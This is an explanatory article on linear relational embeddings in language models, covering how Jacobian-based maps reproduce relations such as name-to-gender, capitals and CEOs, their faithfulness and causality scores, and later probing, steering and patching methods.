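The four names from the earlier table of invented states can illustrate this with a gender relation that has two answers. Suppose the final state also has two numbers, the scores for "woman" and "man", and that Anna and Peter serve as the examples. The model's final state is (3, 2) for Anna and (0, 4) for Peter, so it answers "woman" and "man". Suppose also that the Jacobian is the same at both names, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

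Multiplying this matrix by Anna's state, (3, 1), gives (1, −1), and multiplying it by Peter's, (1, 1), gives (0, 0). Subtracting these results from (3, 2) and (0, 4) gives (2, 3) and (0, 4). The offset is the average of these two differences, (1, 3.5).

| Name | State s | W s | Scores with β = 1 | Answer | Scores with β = 2.25 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 2.5) | man | (3.25, 1.25) | woman |
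| Maria | (5, 3) | (1, −1) | (2, 2.5) | man | (3.25, 1.25) | woman |
| Peter | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 3.5) | man | (1, 3.5) | man |
| Paul | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 3.5) | man | (1, 3.5) | man |

With β = 1, the map returns "man" for everyone, including Anna, who was one of its own examples. The matrix distinguishes the women from the men, but it moves the balance towards "woman" by only 2 points, while the offset favours "man" by 2.5. In the model, going from Peter to Anna moves the balance by 5 points, so the Jacobian underestimates the change by a factor of 2.5. Any β above 1.25 corrects the answers. If the model answers "woman" for Maria and "man" for Paul, faithfulness on these two test names rises from 50 to 100 percent.

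Rohweder and colleagues describe the same effect by rearranging the formula. At β = 1 the map equals

mean of F(sᵢ) + mean of Jᵢ (s − sᵢ).

The first part, which they call the anchor, is the average final state of the examples and is the same for every subject. Only the second part depends on the subject, and when it is too small, the anchor determines the answer. In their version, β multiplies the whole second part, so it scales only the subject's difference from the examples. In the version by Hernandez and colleagues, β multiplies W s and leaves b unchanged. Both versions give the same answers for the four names above.

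For GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues set β to 2.25 for all relations. They tried values from 0 to 5 and picked the one at which faithfulness correlated best, across relations, with their other score, causality. The measured underestimates, which they did not use to set β, are all higher than 2.25.

| β | Mean faithfulness over relations | Correlation with causality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.30 |
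| 1 | 43% | 0.58 |
| 2.25 | 59% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 52% | 0.71 |

In the first row β is 0, so the map ignores the subject and returns one fixed answer per relation. This baseline agrees with the model 17 percent of the time on average. Values of β between 2 and 3 give about the same mean faithfulness, so the exact choice of 2.25 probably matters little for the average. It can still matter for a single relation, because the underestimate varies so much between relations.

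### Changing the answer by inverting the map

A map can give the same answers as the model even if it is unrelated to how the model computes them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore also tested the map in reverse. If it describes what the model does, it should be possible to use it to work out how to change the model's state for Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar".

To get a target, they take another subject for whom the model already gives that answer, such as Cat Stevens. Call this subject's state s′ and its final state o′. If the map is accurate for both musicians, then

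o = β W s + b and o′ = β W s′ + b.

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the offset and leaves o′ − o = β W (s′ − s). The change to make in the subject's state is therefore

Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹ (o′ − o).

In practice, edits of this size were too weak, so Hernandez and colleagues dropped the factor 1/β. For GPT-J the edit they used is 2.25 times as large as the one the map implies. They add it to the hidden state at the subject's last token, let the model run on from there, and count a success if the first token of the new object comes out on top:

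causality score = (number of edits after which the top token is that of o′) / (number of edits).

After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Another edit replaced Apple with Google as the creator of Siri, and the model then wrote about Google Maps.

The inverse W⁻¹ can amplify noise. Any matrix can be broken down into pairs of an input direction vₖ and an output direction uₖ, each pair with a singular value σₖ. The matrix multiplies the input's component along vₖ by σₖ and outputs the result along uₖ. The inverse maps the component along uₖ back to vₖ and divides it by σₖ. Suppose two of the singular values are 2 and 0.01, and that o′ − o has a meaningful component of 1 along the first output direction and noise of 0.1 along the second. Dividing gives 0.5 and 10, so the edit would be almost entirely noise.

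Hernandez and colleagues solve this by keeping only the ρ largest singular values:

Δs = sum over k = 1 to ρ of [uₖ · (o′ − o) / σₖ] vₖ.

The rank of the low-rank inverse, ρ, is chosen separately for each relation. Out of a possible 4,096, it was 17 for the gender of first names, 34 for occupations and 74 for personal characteristics. The highest value was 243, for the opposites of adjectives. The causality score rose with ρ up to about 256 in the plots and then declined, because too low a rank leaves out directions that matter and too high a rank includes noise.

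In the example with four names, W has no ordinary inverse, because it sends both Peter and Paul to (0, 0). It has one non-zero singular value, and its low-rank inverse with ρ = 1 happens to equal W. Suppose Maria's final state is the same as Anna's and Paul's is the same as Peter's. To change Paul's answer to "woman", we multiply o′ − o, which is (3, −2), by the low-rank inverse and get (2.5, −2.5). Dividing by β = 2.25 gives about (1.1, −1.1), which moves Paul from (3, 3) to about (4.1, 1.9). His first number now exceeds his second by 2.2, close to Maria's gap of 2. Without the division, he ends up at (5.5, 0.5), with a gap of 5.

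Neither edit turns Paul's state into Maria's, which is (5, 3). The low-rank inverse makes the smallest change that has the required effect through W and leaves the rest of Paul's state unchanged. Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited state as an approximation of s′, but this is true only of the part of the state that the retained directions cover.

They compared the edit with replacing s with s′, which should do about as well as any edit at that position. For the relations they plotted, the edit did nearly as well as this replacement across layers. To check that the edit does more than write the answer at the subject's position for later layers to copy, they also tried replacing the subject's state with o′ itself or with the output layer's vector for the new token. These substitutions behaved differently from the edit.

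The mean causality score in GPT-J was 81 percent, well above the mean faithfulness of 59 percent, and causality was higher for almost all relations. To score well on faithfulness, the map has to replace the later layers and still rank the right token above 50,000 others. For causality, it only has to push the state in roughly the right direction, because the model's own later layers then compute the answer. A map with badly wrong proportions can therefore pass the causality test but fail the faithfulness test. With gender, the only possible edit is from one answer to the other, so the direction still has to be right, but there is no third answer the edit could produce by mistake.

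### Choosing the layer

The remaining choice is which layer to take s from. Hernandez and colleagues searched over layers and ranks for each relation and kept the combination with the highest causality score. When they instead chose the combination with the highest faithfulness, the correlation between faithfulness and causality across relations fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

In GPT-J, every chosen layer was layer 11 of 28 or earlier. It was layer 1 for personal characteristics and gender, and layer 4 for occupations and gender. For first names, the choice was the token's initial vector, before any layer has updated it. This vector is the same in every sentence, like the word vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The map for first names is therefore meant to describe how the model uses a fixed word vector, and it doesn't depend on the model having gathered information about a person.

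Linear maps computed from later layers often work badly. For athletes and their sports, faithfulness was high from layer 7 to layer 17 and then collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the state at a token both holds information about the current word and prepares the prediction of the next one, and that in later layers the information used for prediction dominates. To test this, they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name. Predicting the next token then meant recalling the sport, and faithfulness no longer dropped in the later layers.

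The causality score starts to fall at earlier layers than faithfulness does. An edit at layer 15 changes one state at one position, but attention in earlier layers may already have copied information about the original subject to later positions. Replacing s with s′ outright also becomes less effective at similar layers, so the earlier fall is probably due to editing only a single state, not to the linear map.

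### How the map differs from a trained probe

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn to solve the task itself, in which case its accuracy overstates what the model represents. An LRE is not trained. It uses labels only to choose the examples and supply the answers in the prompt, and the entries of W are derivatives of the model's own computation. If the later layers ignored some part of the subject's state, the derivatives for that part would be zero, so the LRE could not use it, but a probe could.

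Using derivatives also means that eight examples can be enough to estimate a matrix with more than 16 million entries. Each Jacobian supplies a value for every entry, whereas eight pairs of states s and o place very few constraints on the matrix, so a regression has to fill in the rest by some other rule. When Hernandez and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the same eight examples, it was less faithful than the LRE in all four categories. The design of this comparison favours the LRE, since regressions improve with more data. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains a map for each relation on a larger set of facts. Valer and colleagues also train their maps, and they call the Jacobian approximation crude.

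An LRE also differs from a gender probe in its output. The probe assigns one of two labels to any state, even one for "London Bridge", while the LRE returns a state that the output layer can turn into any token, not just "woman" or "man".

Hernandez and colleagues still do some fitting, because they choose β, the layer and the rank by looking at the scores. These are three numbers, two of them specific to the relation, while a probe learns 4,097. But for a relation with 11 test subjects, a search over 28 layers and many ranks can find a combination that scores well partly by luck.

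## Which relations turned out to be linear, gender among them

In GPT-J, the linear map gave the same answer as the model for more than 60 percent of test subjects in 22 of the 46 relations that Hernandez and colleagues scored. The extremes are far apart, with 98 percent for the comparative forms of adjectives and 6 percent for the CEOs of companies. Averaging the scores within each category of the dataset gives this picture:

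| Category | Relations scored | Mean faithfulness | Relations above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (includes gender) | 6 | 83% | 6 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 78% | 4 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 64% | 5 |
| Factual | 26 | 48% | 7 |

The bias relations score highest, but they are also the easiest to guess, because four of the six have only two possible answers and none has more than eight. The factual relations, which make up more than half of the dataset, score lowest, with 19 of the 26 at 60 percent or lower. These results don't support a general claim that language models recall facts through linear maps.

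### Simpler maps do worse

The map built by Hernandez and colleagues scored 59 percent on average. They compared it with four alternatives to test whether a cruder linear function could do as well, and their map was the most faithful in all four categories.

The simplest alternative passes the subject's state unchanged to the output layer. This would work if the state at "Davis" already had "trumpet" as its top-scoring token. This alternative scored low, so the later layers must change the state before the model outputs the answer. The map that only adds an offset also scored low.

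A third alternative computed the map in the usual way but used the token's initial vector as input. The initial vector for "Davis" is the same for Miles Davis and Bette Davis, so no map could get both professions from it. This version did much worse overall, which indicates that the map usually depends on information that the early layers add. The fourth alternative was the regression on eight examples.

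### The scores for gender

The table sets the three gender relations that have scores beside one factual relation that did well and two that failed.

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality score | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and gender | 2 | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| First name and gender | 2 | 80% | 94% | Initial vector |
| Characteristic and gender | 2 | 77% | 97% | 1 |
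| Country and capital | 24 | 88% | 99% | 3 |
| Company and CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% | 6 |
| Person and father | 968 | 7% | 28% | 8 |

The map did better on occupations than on first names, even though most first names have a conventional gender and occupations don't. But the test included so few names and occupations that the order of the three relations isn't reliable. The 80 percent score for first names means that the map disagreed with GPT-J on about two names out of 11. That score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 16 points, compared with 4 points for occupations.

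Relations with two possible answers don't always score high. The relation between occupations and age, for example, reached only 68 percent, although its causality score was 100 percent, the same as for occupations and gender. In relations with two answers, the causality score therefore does little to distinguish maps that reproduce the model well from those that do so moderately well.

The capital relation is more impressive than any of the gender relations because the map must produce a different city for each country. Its output matched the model's 88 percent of the time for capitals and 92 percent of the time for largest cities.

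### Why university degrees are missing

The fourth gender relation, for university degrees, has no score for GPT-J, almost certainly because GPT-J gave the listed gender too rarely. Hernandez and colleagues did not fit a map when a model answered fewer than eight of a relation's pairs correctly, and the 96 bias pairs that GPT-J answered correctly all belong to the other six relations.

One version of the paper's appendix lists 0 of 38 degrees correct for GPT-J, 12 for GPT-2 XL and 31 for LLaMA-13B. It also lists 0 for occupations and gender, a relation on which GPT-J later scored nearly perfectly, so the zeros probably depend a lot on how the researchers prompted the model and counted its answers. The missing row is not a failed test of linearity. Christ and colleagues later included degrees among their gender maps for GPT-J.

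The filter removes answers that differ from the stereotype listed in the dataset, so it can exclude a gender relation even if the model answers consistently. Suppose GPT-J answered "woman" for every degree that the dataset labels "man", and "man" for every degree labeled "woman". A linear map might reproduce those answers perfectly, but this procedure would never test it.

### What it means that the initial vector worked best for names

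The initial vector worked best for only two relations, the one for first names and the one between US presidents and the years of their elections. The linear map for names therefore replaces all 28 layers of GPT-J, and it still gives the model's answer four times out of five.

The gender of a first name seems to be part of what the model stores about the word itself. This limits what the map can describe. "Andrea" is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, but the map uses only the initial vector, so it has to assign the same gender in both cases. If the tokenizer splits a name into several tokens, the map uses only the last one.

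The choice of layer is weak evidence about where the model represents gender, which may be just as easy to read in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues chose each layer by its causality score, which favours early layers because attention has not yet copied information about the subject to other positions. For a single-token name, replacing its initial vector with that of another name is exactly the same as typing the other name, so an edit at that point is likely to succeed.

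The best layers for characteristics and occupations were also early. Many of these subjects are ordinary words, and the model probably needs little processing to find the gender associated with them. By comparison, the best layer was 8 for the occupations of named people and 9 for the instruments musicians play.

### Why the map fails for CEOs and fathers

GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, so missing knowledge does not explain the 6 percent result. None of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6 percent on this relation. They conclude that the model recalls these facts through some nonlinear procedure.

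They noticed that the relations with the worst scores have people or companies as their answers. They tentatively suggested that there are so many possible people and companies that the model can't reliably encode them linearly at a single layer and needs a more complicated encoding. The scores partly fit this explanation. The map's answer matched the model's 14 percent of the time for mothers, with 962 possible answers, and 21 percent of the time for company headquarters, with 163.

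But the number of answers can't be the whole explanation. The superlatives of adjectives have 79 answers and scored 93 percent, while the relation between a Pokémon and its evolved form has 44 and scored 15 percent. The relation between a city and its country has 21 answers, slightly fewer than the relation between a country and its capital, but it scored only 44 percent. Superlatives may be easier because the answer follows from the form of the subject, as "fastest" does from "fast", whereas the word "Apple" doesn't indicate who runs the company. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) instead relates linearity to how often the facts occur in the training text. It leaves out gender and occupation, on the grounds that "pilot" doesn't map to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris".

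A relation could also look nonlinear because it was tested at the wrong layer. The relation between athletes and their sports, for example, would look nonlinear if tested only at layer 20. But the choice of layer can't explain the result for CEOs, because the map did badly on that relation at every layer.

Relations that score low on faithfulness mostly score low on causality too. The correlation between the two scores across relations was 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. Some of this agreement is built in, since the researchers chose the scaling factor β to maximize it. The agreement is also much better at the extremes than in the middle. For foods and the countries they come from, faithfulness was 51 percent and the causality score 97 percent, which would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the relation is linear.

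### Do other models have the same linear relations?

The ranking of relations by linearity is partly similar across models. Hernandez and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. With a correlation of 0.58, many relations could be linear in one model and not in the other. All three models are from 2023 or earlier.

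Later studies measured faithfulness again in newer models. One of them, *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (January 2026), covers a Gemma, a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. Its own measure of linearity, based on cosine similarity, had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with faithfulness in the four models. So the differences between relations don't seem to come only from the way faithfulness counts top tokens.

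Rohweder and colleagues measured 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. They left out every relation whose subjects are occupations, characteristics or degrees, because their method uses the phrase "is known for", which makes no sense after such subjects. Their main results therefore don't cover three of the four gender relations, including the one with the 98 percent score.

### Word forms need only a matrix

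*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) tested which of the two parts of a map W s + b a relation needs, using the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, in four groups: inflection ("car" and "cars"), derivation ("bake" and "baker"), word meaning, and encyclopedic facts. Only one relation is about gender, and it pairs words such as "actor" and "actress".

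The researchers computed W and b from derivatives, as Hernandez and colleagues had, then compared the full map with W alone in GPT-J. For each relation, they took the best result from layers 3 to 9 and averaged it over four runs.

| Relations in GPT-J | Full map | Matrix only |
|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between word forms | 95% | 90% |
| Other relations | 61% | 40% |

Dropping the offset lowers the score by 5 points for word forms and by 21 points, about a third of the score, for the other relations. Adding an offset without using the matrix reproduced word forms poorly.

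Some relations have the opposite pattern. In Llama-7b, the researchers tested plurals and the colours of things in languages other than English. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the full map scored 68 percent and the matrix alone 56 percent. For colours, the full map scored 70 percent and the matrix alone only 19 percent. Adding the offset to the unchanged subject state scored 45 percent. Presumably the offset pushes the output towards colour words in general, which is often enough to produce the right one because there are few common colours.

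Gender is like colour in that many subjects share a few answers, so an offset might well contribute a lot for gender too. But the study didn't test a relation between names or occupations and gender. It also didn't test causality, so it shows which form of map reproduces the answers, but not whether the model computes them that way.

### A stricter definition that depends on the list of pairs

Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, used a different definition of a linear relation. They apply one matrix, L, to the vector of the first word and another, R, to the vector of the second. The relation is linear if

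L a = R b

for every related pair of words a and b, and for no unrelated pair. In practice they look for matrices that bring related pairs as close together as possible while keeping the squared distance between L a and R b at 1 or more for every unrelated pair. The error is the average squared distance for the related pairs, so 0 is a perfect fit.

They doubled BATS to 100 pairs per relation, or more where a word has several partners. They then tested GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, and vectors from two transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

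| Relations | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and derivation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encyclopedic facts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Word meaning | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found that relations in which each word has one partner fit best. The error was about 0.33 for opposites such as "up" and "down", and above 1 for parts and wholes, where most words have several partners. Hindi, which is strongly associated with India, fits well, but English, which many countries share, does not.

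This looks like independent support for the results on GPT-J, but much of the pattern follows from the definition. Suppose the list of related pairs contains India and Hindi, India and English, and the UK and English. Write d(a, b) for L a − R b. Then, whatever the vectors are,

d(UK, Hindi) = d(UK, English) − d(India, English) + d(India, Hindi).

If the three related pairs all give zero, the unrelated pair of the UK and Hindi gives zero too. The overlapping pairs, rather than the language model, make it impossible for any matrices to meet the definition for such a list.

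The perfect scores for word forms are just as uninformative. The researchers measured the error on the same pairs they used to find the matrices. GloVe has 300 numbers per word and the transformers have more, so with one partner per word and only one or two hundred pairs, suitable matrices exist for almost any vectors, even random ones. A test on new pairs would show whether the matrices had captured a regularity. The study is therefore much weaker evidence than the faithfulness scores, which Hernandez and colleagues measured on subjects they had not used to compute the map.

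The problem with India and the UK doesn't arise for gender as researchers usually label it, because each name has only one label. Many names can share the label "woman" without forcing an unrelated pair to fit the relation.

### Family relations that fit a bilinear map

The failure for fathers and mothers might mean that these relations have no simple structure, or a simple structure of another kind. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found an example of the second possibility in small models they trained themselves (*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*).

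The training data described 1,000 invented families of ten people each, using eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister). For half of the families, the researchers left out every statement about fathers and mothers. A model could still infer these from the other statements, since a person who has a son is that son's parent. Many models failed to do so, which is an instance of the reversal curse, where a model that learns "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". Some models trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, correctly answered almost all of the questions about the omitted statements.

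Kim and colleagues then compared three probes on a model that had succeeded and on one that had failed. The linear probe was the LRE, computed from derivatives at ten examples. The translational probe added one vector per relation to the subject's state. The bilinear probe gave a score to each pair of people,

score(s, o) = s · (M o),

where s and o are the hidden states of the two people at the same layer and M is a matrix for the relation. They fitted M on 125 families and tested it on 125 others. A probe that recognized the family and the relation but ignored the subject would be right a third of the time, because each family has three candidates for each relation.

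In the successful model, the bilinear probe peaked above 95 percent in the middle layers, while the linear and translational probes stayed near or below one third. All three did badly in the model that had failed. The bilinear matrices also behaved like the relations they represented. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a usable matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father".

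The scores make the comparison look more clear-cut than it is. The bilinear score equals (Mᵀ s) · o, where Mᵀ is M with rows and columns swapped, so the bilinear probe also applies a linear map to the subject's state. It compares the result with the hidden state of another person, while the LRE has to produce a final state that the output layer turns into the right first name. Unlike the LRE, the bilinear probe is also trained on a large set of labelled pairs of people. But Kim and colleagues tried the LRE with 100 and 500 examples and found no reason to use more than ten, so a shortage of examples is probably not why it failed.

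As evidence beyond the probes, the researchers used further training to change one woman's husband at a time, making 50 such edits per model. They then checked whether related facts changed too, such as who the children's father was. Every model learned the new husband, but only those with the bilinear structure reliably updated the related facts. The probe's peak accuracy accounted for 94 percent of the variation between models in how well they updated these facts.

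A relation can therefore have a low faithfulness score and still have a simple, useful structure that the LRE misses. Kim and colleagues trained on clean, artificial text, and they leave open whether large pretrained models represent any relations this way. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether a bilinear probe would succeed on the father and CEO facts that GPT-J can recall.

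## What later methods built on the linear maps

The maps fail for the CEO and father relations, but when a map reproduces the model's answers well, researchers can use it to read a chosen attribute from a hidden state and use its inverse to get a direction for each possible answer. Other researchers reused only the relation dataset and its templates, to test methods that read hidden states without a linear map.

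### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues put their own maps to use in what they call an attribute lens. It extends an older technique, the logit lens, which passes a hidden state h directly to the output layer D to get a ranking of possible next tokens. The attribute lens applies the map for one relation first:

logit lens = D(h)

attribute lens = D(LRE(h))

Lenses for sports and universities both gave high-probability answers about Bill Bradley when applied to GPT-J's hidden states for the text "Bill Bradley was a", which mentions neither subject. Bradley, a US senator, had been a basketball player and had gone to Princeton. Rohweder and colleagues later built an entity lens, which uses a single neutral prompt instead of a separate template for each relation.

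Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the lens can recover a fact that the model doesn't output. They took facts that GPT-J otherwise got right and wrote two kinds of prompts to make it state falsehoods instead, with 11,891 prompts of each kind. One kind states a falsehood such as "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and then begins the sentence a third time. The other states it once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, which is England in this example.

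| Bait and method | Correct answer ranked first | In the top two | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, model's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Repetition, attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction, model's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction, attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The lens scores are close to 59 percent, the maps' mean faithfulness without bait. The two averages weight the relations differently, so the comparison is rough, but the bait seems to leave most of the information in the subject's state intact. The false answer displaces the correct one later in the computation.

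Even without any bait, the maps' predictions differ from the model's so often that a mismatch between the lens and the output is poor evidence that the output is false. The lens is more useful for a relation with a faithful map, such as capitals, and nearly useless for CEOs. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that their maps could also reveal a model's biases. For example, a gender lens could show which gender GPT-J associates with an occupation in a sentence that doesn't mention gender. They add that edits based on the maps might remove a bias only superficially.

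### One direction for each answer

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted the maps to get a direction for each answer, such as "located in France". They call such a direction a linear relational concept. Starting from o = W s + b, they solve for the subject's state with the low-rank inverse W†, average over examples that share an answer, and scale the result to length 1:

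v = (mean of W†(o − b)) / (length of that mean).

These methods classify a subject by taking the dot product of its state with each answer's direction and choosing the answer with the largest product. To change the model's answer, they subtract the old answer's direction from the state and add the new one's. They don't need the scaling factor β, because scaling to length 1 would cancel it.

In the example with four invented names, W† equals W and the offset b is (1, 3.5). Anna's final state of (3, 2) gives W†(2, −1.5) = (1.75, −1.75), and Peter's (0, 4) gives (−0.75, 0.75). After scaling, the direction for "woman" is about (0.71, −0.71) and the direction for "man" is its opposite. Anna and Maria both score 1.41 for "woman" and −1.41 for "man", so both are classified correctly. Peter and Paul score 0 for both answers, so the answers tie. The probe in the earlier example avoided such ties with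 its constant of −1, but Chanin and colleagues leave out the constant because they want each concept to be only a direction.

They also changed the maps. In Llama2-7b, they took the answer's state from layer 21 instead of the final layer, and averaged it over all of the answer's tokens instead of using only the first.

For comparison, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that puts the boundary between groups as far as possible from the nearest examples. They also tried averaging the subject states that share an answer. All methods used the relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, except relations in which every subject has a different answer. They excluded capitals, for instance, because a direction for "Paris" needs one country for training and another for testing, and only France has Paris as its capital.

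| Method | Accuracy, Llama2-7b | Steering success, Llama2-7b | Accuracy, GPT-J | Steering success, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational concepts | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Same, with first token and final layer | 74% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| SVM | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Averaged states | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

The advantage in steering is the firmer result, because it was statistically significant in both models and in all five random splits of the data. Steering counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. This is easier than making the new answer the top token, but the same rule applied to every method.

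The advantage in accuracy is less certain. The version closest to the original maps did about as well as the SVM in Llama2-7b, so almost all of the gain there came from changing the layer and averaging over tokens. In GPT-J, the gain was not statistically significant, and when every test example counted equally, the SVM was more accurate in two of the five splits. Chanin and colleagues also trained the SVM without a constant term and scaled its weights to length 1. This makes the two methods comparable as directions, but an ordinary SVM might have classified better.

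The choice of layer involves a trade-off between accuracy and steering. When Chanin and colleagues took the subject's state from layers between 10 and 21 of Llama2-7b, accuracy rose up to layer 19, but steering worked best at the earliest layers. They attribute the lower accuracy of early layers to the feed-forward networks, which have not yet added all the relevant information. They had hoped to avoid the trade-off by editing the subject's state at every layer instead of just one. Similarly, the more accurate probes for chat users were worse at steering.

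Chanin and colleagues built each direction from a map based on a single example. Accuracy was 69 percent when the example had a different answer from the direction's and 31 percent when it had the same answer. This is puzzling, because one would expect a city in France to be the best example for the direction "located in France". They don't know why this happens, though they suspect that different answers have a regularizing effect.

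The formula suggests a possible reason. For a map computed at one subject s₀, with Jacobian J and final state o₀, the offset is b = o₀ − J s₀. If the answer's state also comes from s₀, then

W†(o₀ − b) = W† J s₀,

which is just the part of s₀ that the low-rank inverse retains. It contains no comparison between France and any other country. If the map comes from a subject s₁ with a different answer o₁, and Jacobian J₁, the result is

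W†(o₀ − b) = W†(o₀ − o₁) + W† J₁ s₁.

The first term is now a difference between two answers, and a classifier needs such a difference to tell them apart.

Unlike an LRE, this method needs at least one training example for each answer. This isn't a limitation for gender, since two directions cover every answer.

### Letting the model read its own states

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the model's later layers, which a linear map would replace, and changes their input by copying a subject's hidden state from one text into a new prompt. For example, the state for "United States" can replace the state at "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x". If the model continues with "New York City", the copied state contained enough information about the country for the model to produce the answer. *Patchscopes* treats the attribute lens as one case of this scheme,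 in which a linear map carries the state straight to the final layer.

They took 8 commonsense and 25 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, and none of the gender relations. After filtering, 12 relations with 1,453 data points remained for GPT-J. The comparison was with logistic regression probes trained on the same subject states, averaged over layers. The new method did significantly better on six relations and significantly worse on one, with no clear difference on the other five. These are some of the scores:

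| Relation | Linear probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Food and country of origin | 5% | 64% |
| Company and CEO | 5% | 48% |
| Country and currency | 18% | 51% |
| Athlete and position | 76% | 72% |
| Object and category | 66% | 55% |

The scoring favours the Patchscope, which counts as correct if the answer appears in the first 20 tokens when the state is copied into at least one layer of the new prompt. In GPT-J that gives it 28 attempts to the probe's one. The probe also can't output an answer missing from its training data, and half of the relations had fewer than 40 data points. On capitals, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues report separately, the probe scored zero and the Patchscope 62 percent. The linear map of Hernandez and colleagues worked well on capitals, so the probe's zero isn't evidence that the relation is nonlinear.

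The result for CEOs is more interesting because the linear map failed on that relation. But the Patchscope doesn't show that the company's state already contains the CEO's name, because the layers after the copied state can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. Copying an early state of "Apple" into an early layer is almost the same as typing "Apple" into the new prompt, and the Patchscope's advantage over the probe was most consistent in early layers. The result is therefore compatible with the nonlinear recall that Hernandez and colleagues suspected.

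Templates can also combine two relations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked Vicuna-13B, a chat model, questions such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script, and selected 46 for which it could give both facts separately. It answered 20 percent correctly when asked directly and 36 percent when told to think step by step. Copying the model's internal state for the company into the company's place in the second question raised accuracy to 50 percent. Again, a question counted as correct if any pair of layers worked, and the researchers had to specify where one question ended and the other began.

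Researchers can also copy the relation instead of the subject. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, used 22 relations from the same dataset and prompts of the form "Given [subject], the [relation] of this one is". In Mistral-7B, restoring noisy states at the last position indicated that layers 4 to 15 carry information about the relation but not the subject, and that later layers carry both.

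Wang and colleagues then copied the states at the last position of one prompt into a prompt with a different subject and relation. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of France and the second for the currency of Japan. The answer should be Tokyo if only the relation moves, and Paris if the subject moves too. When they copied the states up to a layer between 9 and 17, the relation alone moved in 82 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the relation. When they also copied the states from layer 18 onwards, the subject moved too in 87 to 98 percent of cases. The relation therefore seems to be represented by a vector at the end of the prompt that can be moved to another prompt. This is compatible with the view that a relation is a linear map, since the vector could select the computation and the matrix could approximate its effect on the subject.

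### Do verbal readers need the hidden states?

Several newer tools use a language model as a reader to describe a hidden state in ordinary language. However, the reader's answer may come from what it learned in training rather than from the hidden state. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions contain anything beyond what the reader could infer from the text. They used six relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, including currencies, sports and constellations. They tested two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a copy of the model to answer questions about hidden states. As a baseline, they gave a copy without this training the original text and the question, but no hidden states.

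| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, no hidden states | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Neither reader beat the baseline on average, so success on these relations can't show that a reader is reporting what another model's states contain. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the hidden states, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. For most relations, this worked about as well as LIT.

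They also trained the target model, but not the reader model, on biographies of invented people. When the attributes fitted the names, so that a name suggested a country, LIT named the right country for 72 percent of people. When they shuffled the attributes, this fell to 3 percent. When both the people and the attributes were pure fantasy, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every attribute, even though the target model had learned the answers. The 72 percent therefore came mostly from the reader model's own associations with names.

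The same problem would be severe for gender, because a reader that receives the state for "Anna" only has to recover the name to answer "woman". A useful test needs people whose gender the target model has learned but whose names and descriptions don't reveal it.

Li and colleagues also reversed the situation, giving the reader knowledge of fantasy people that the target model lacked. The readers named the correct attributes in 12 to 50 percent of cases, although the target's states could not have contained them. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the higher scores are hard to explain by luck alone. When both models knew the fantasy people, a linear probe scored between 18 and 38 percent on the different attributes, about as well as LIT. Li and colleagues consider the probe's information more likely than LIT's to come from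 the hidden states, since a probe has no knowledge of the world before its training.

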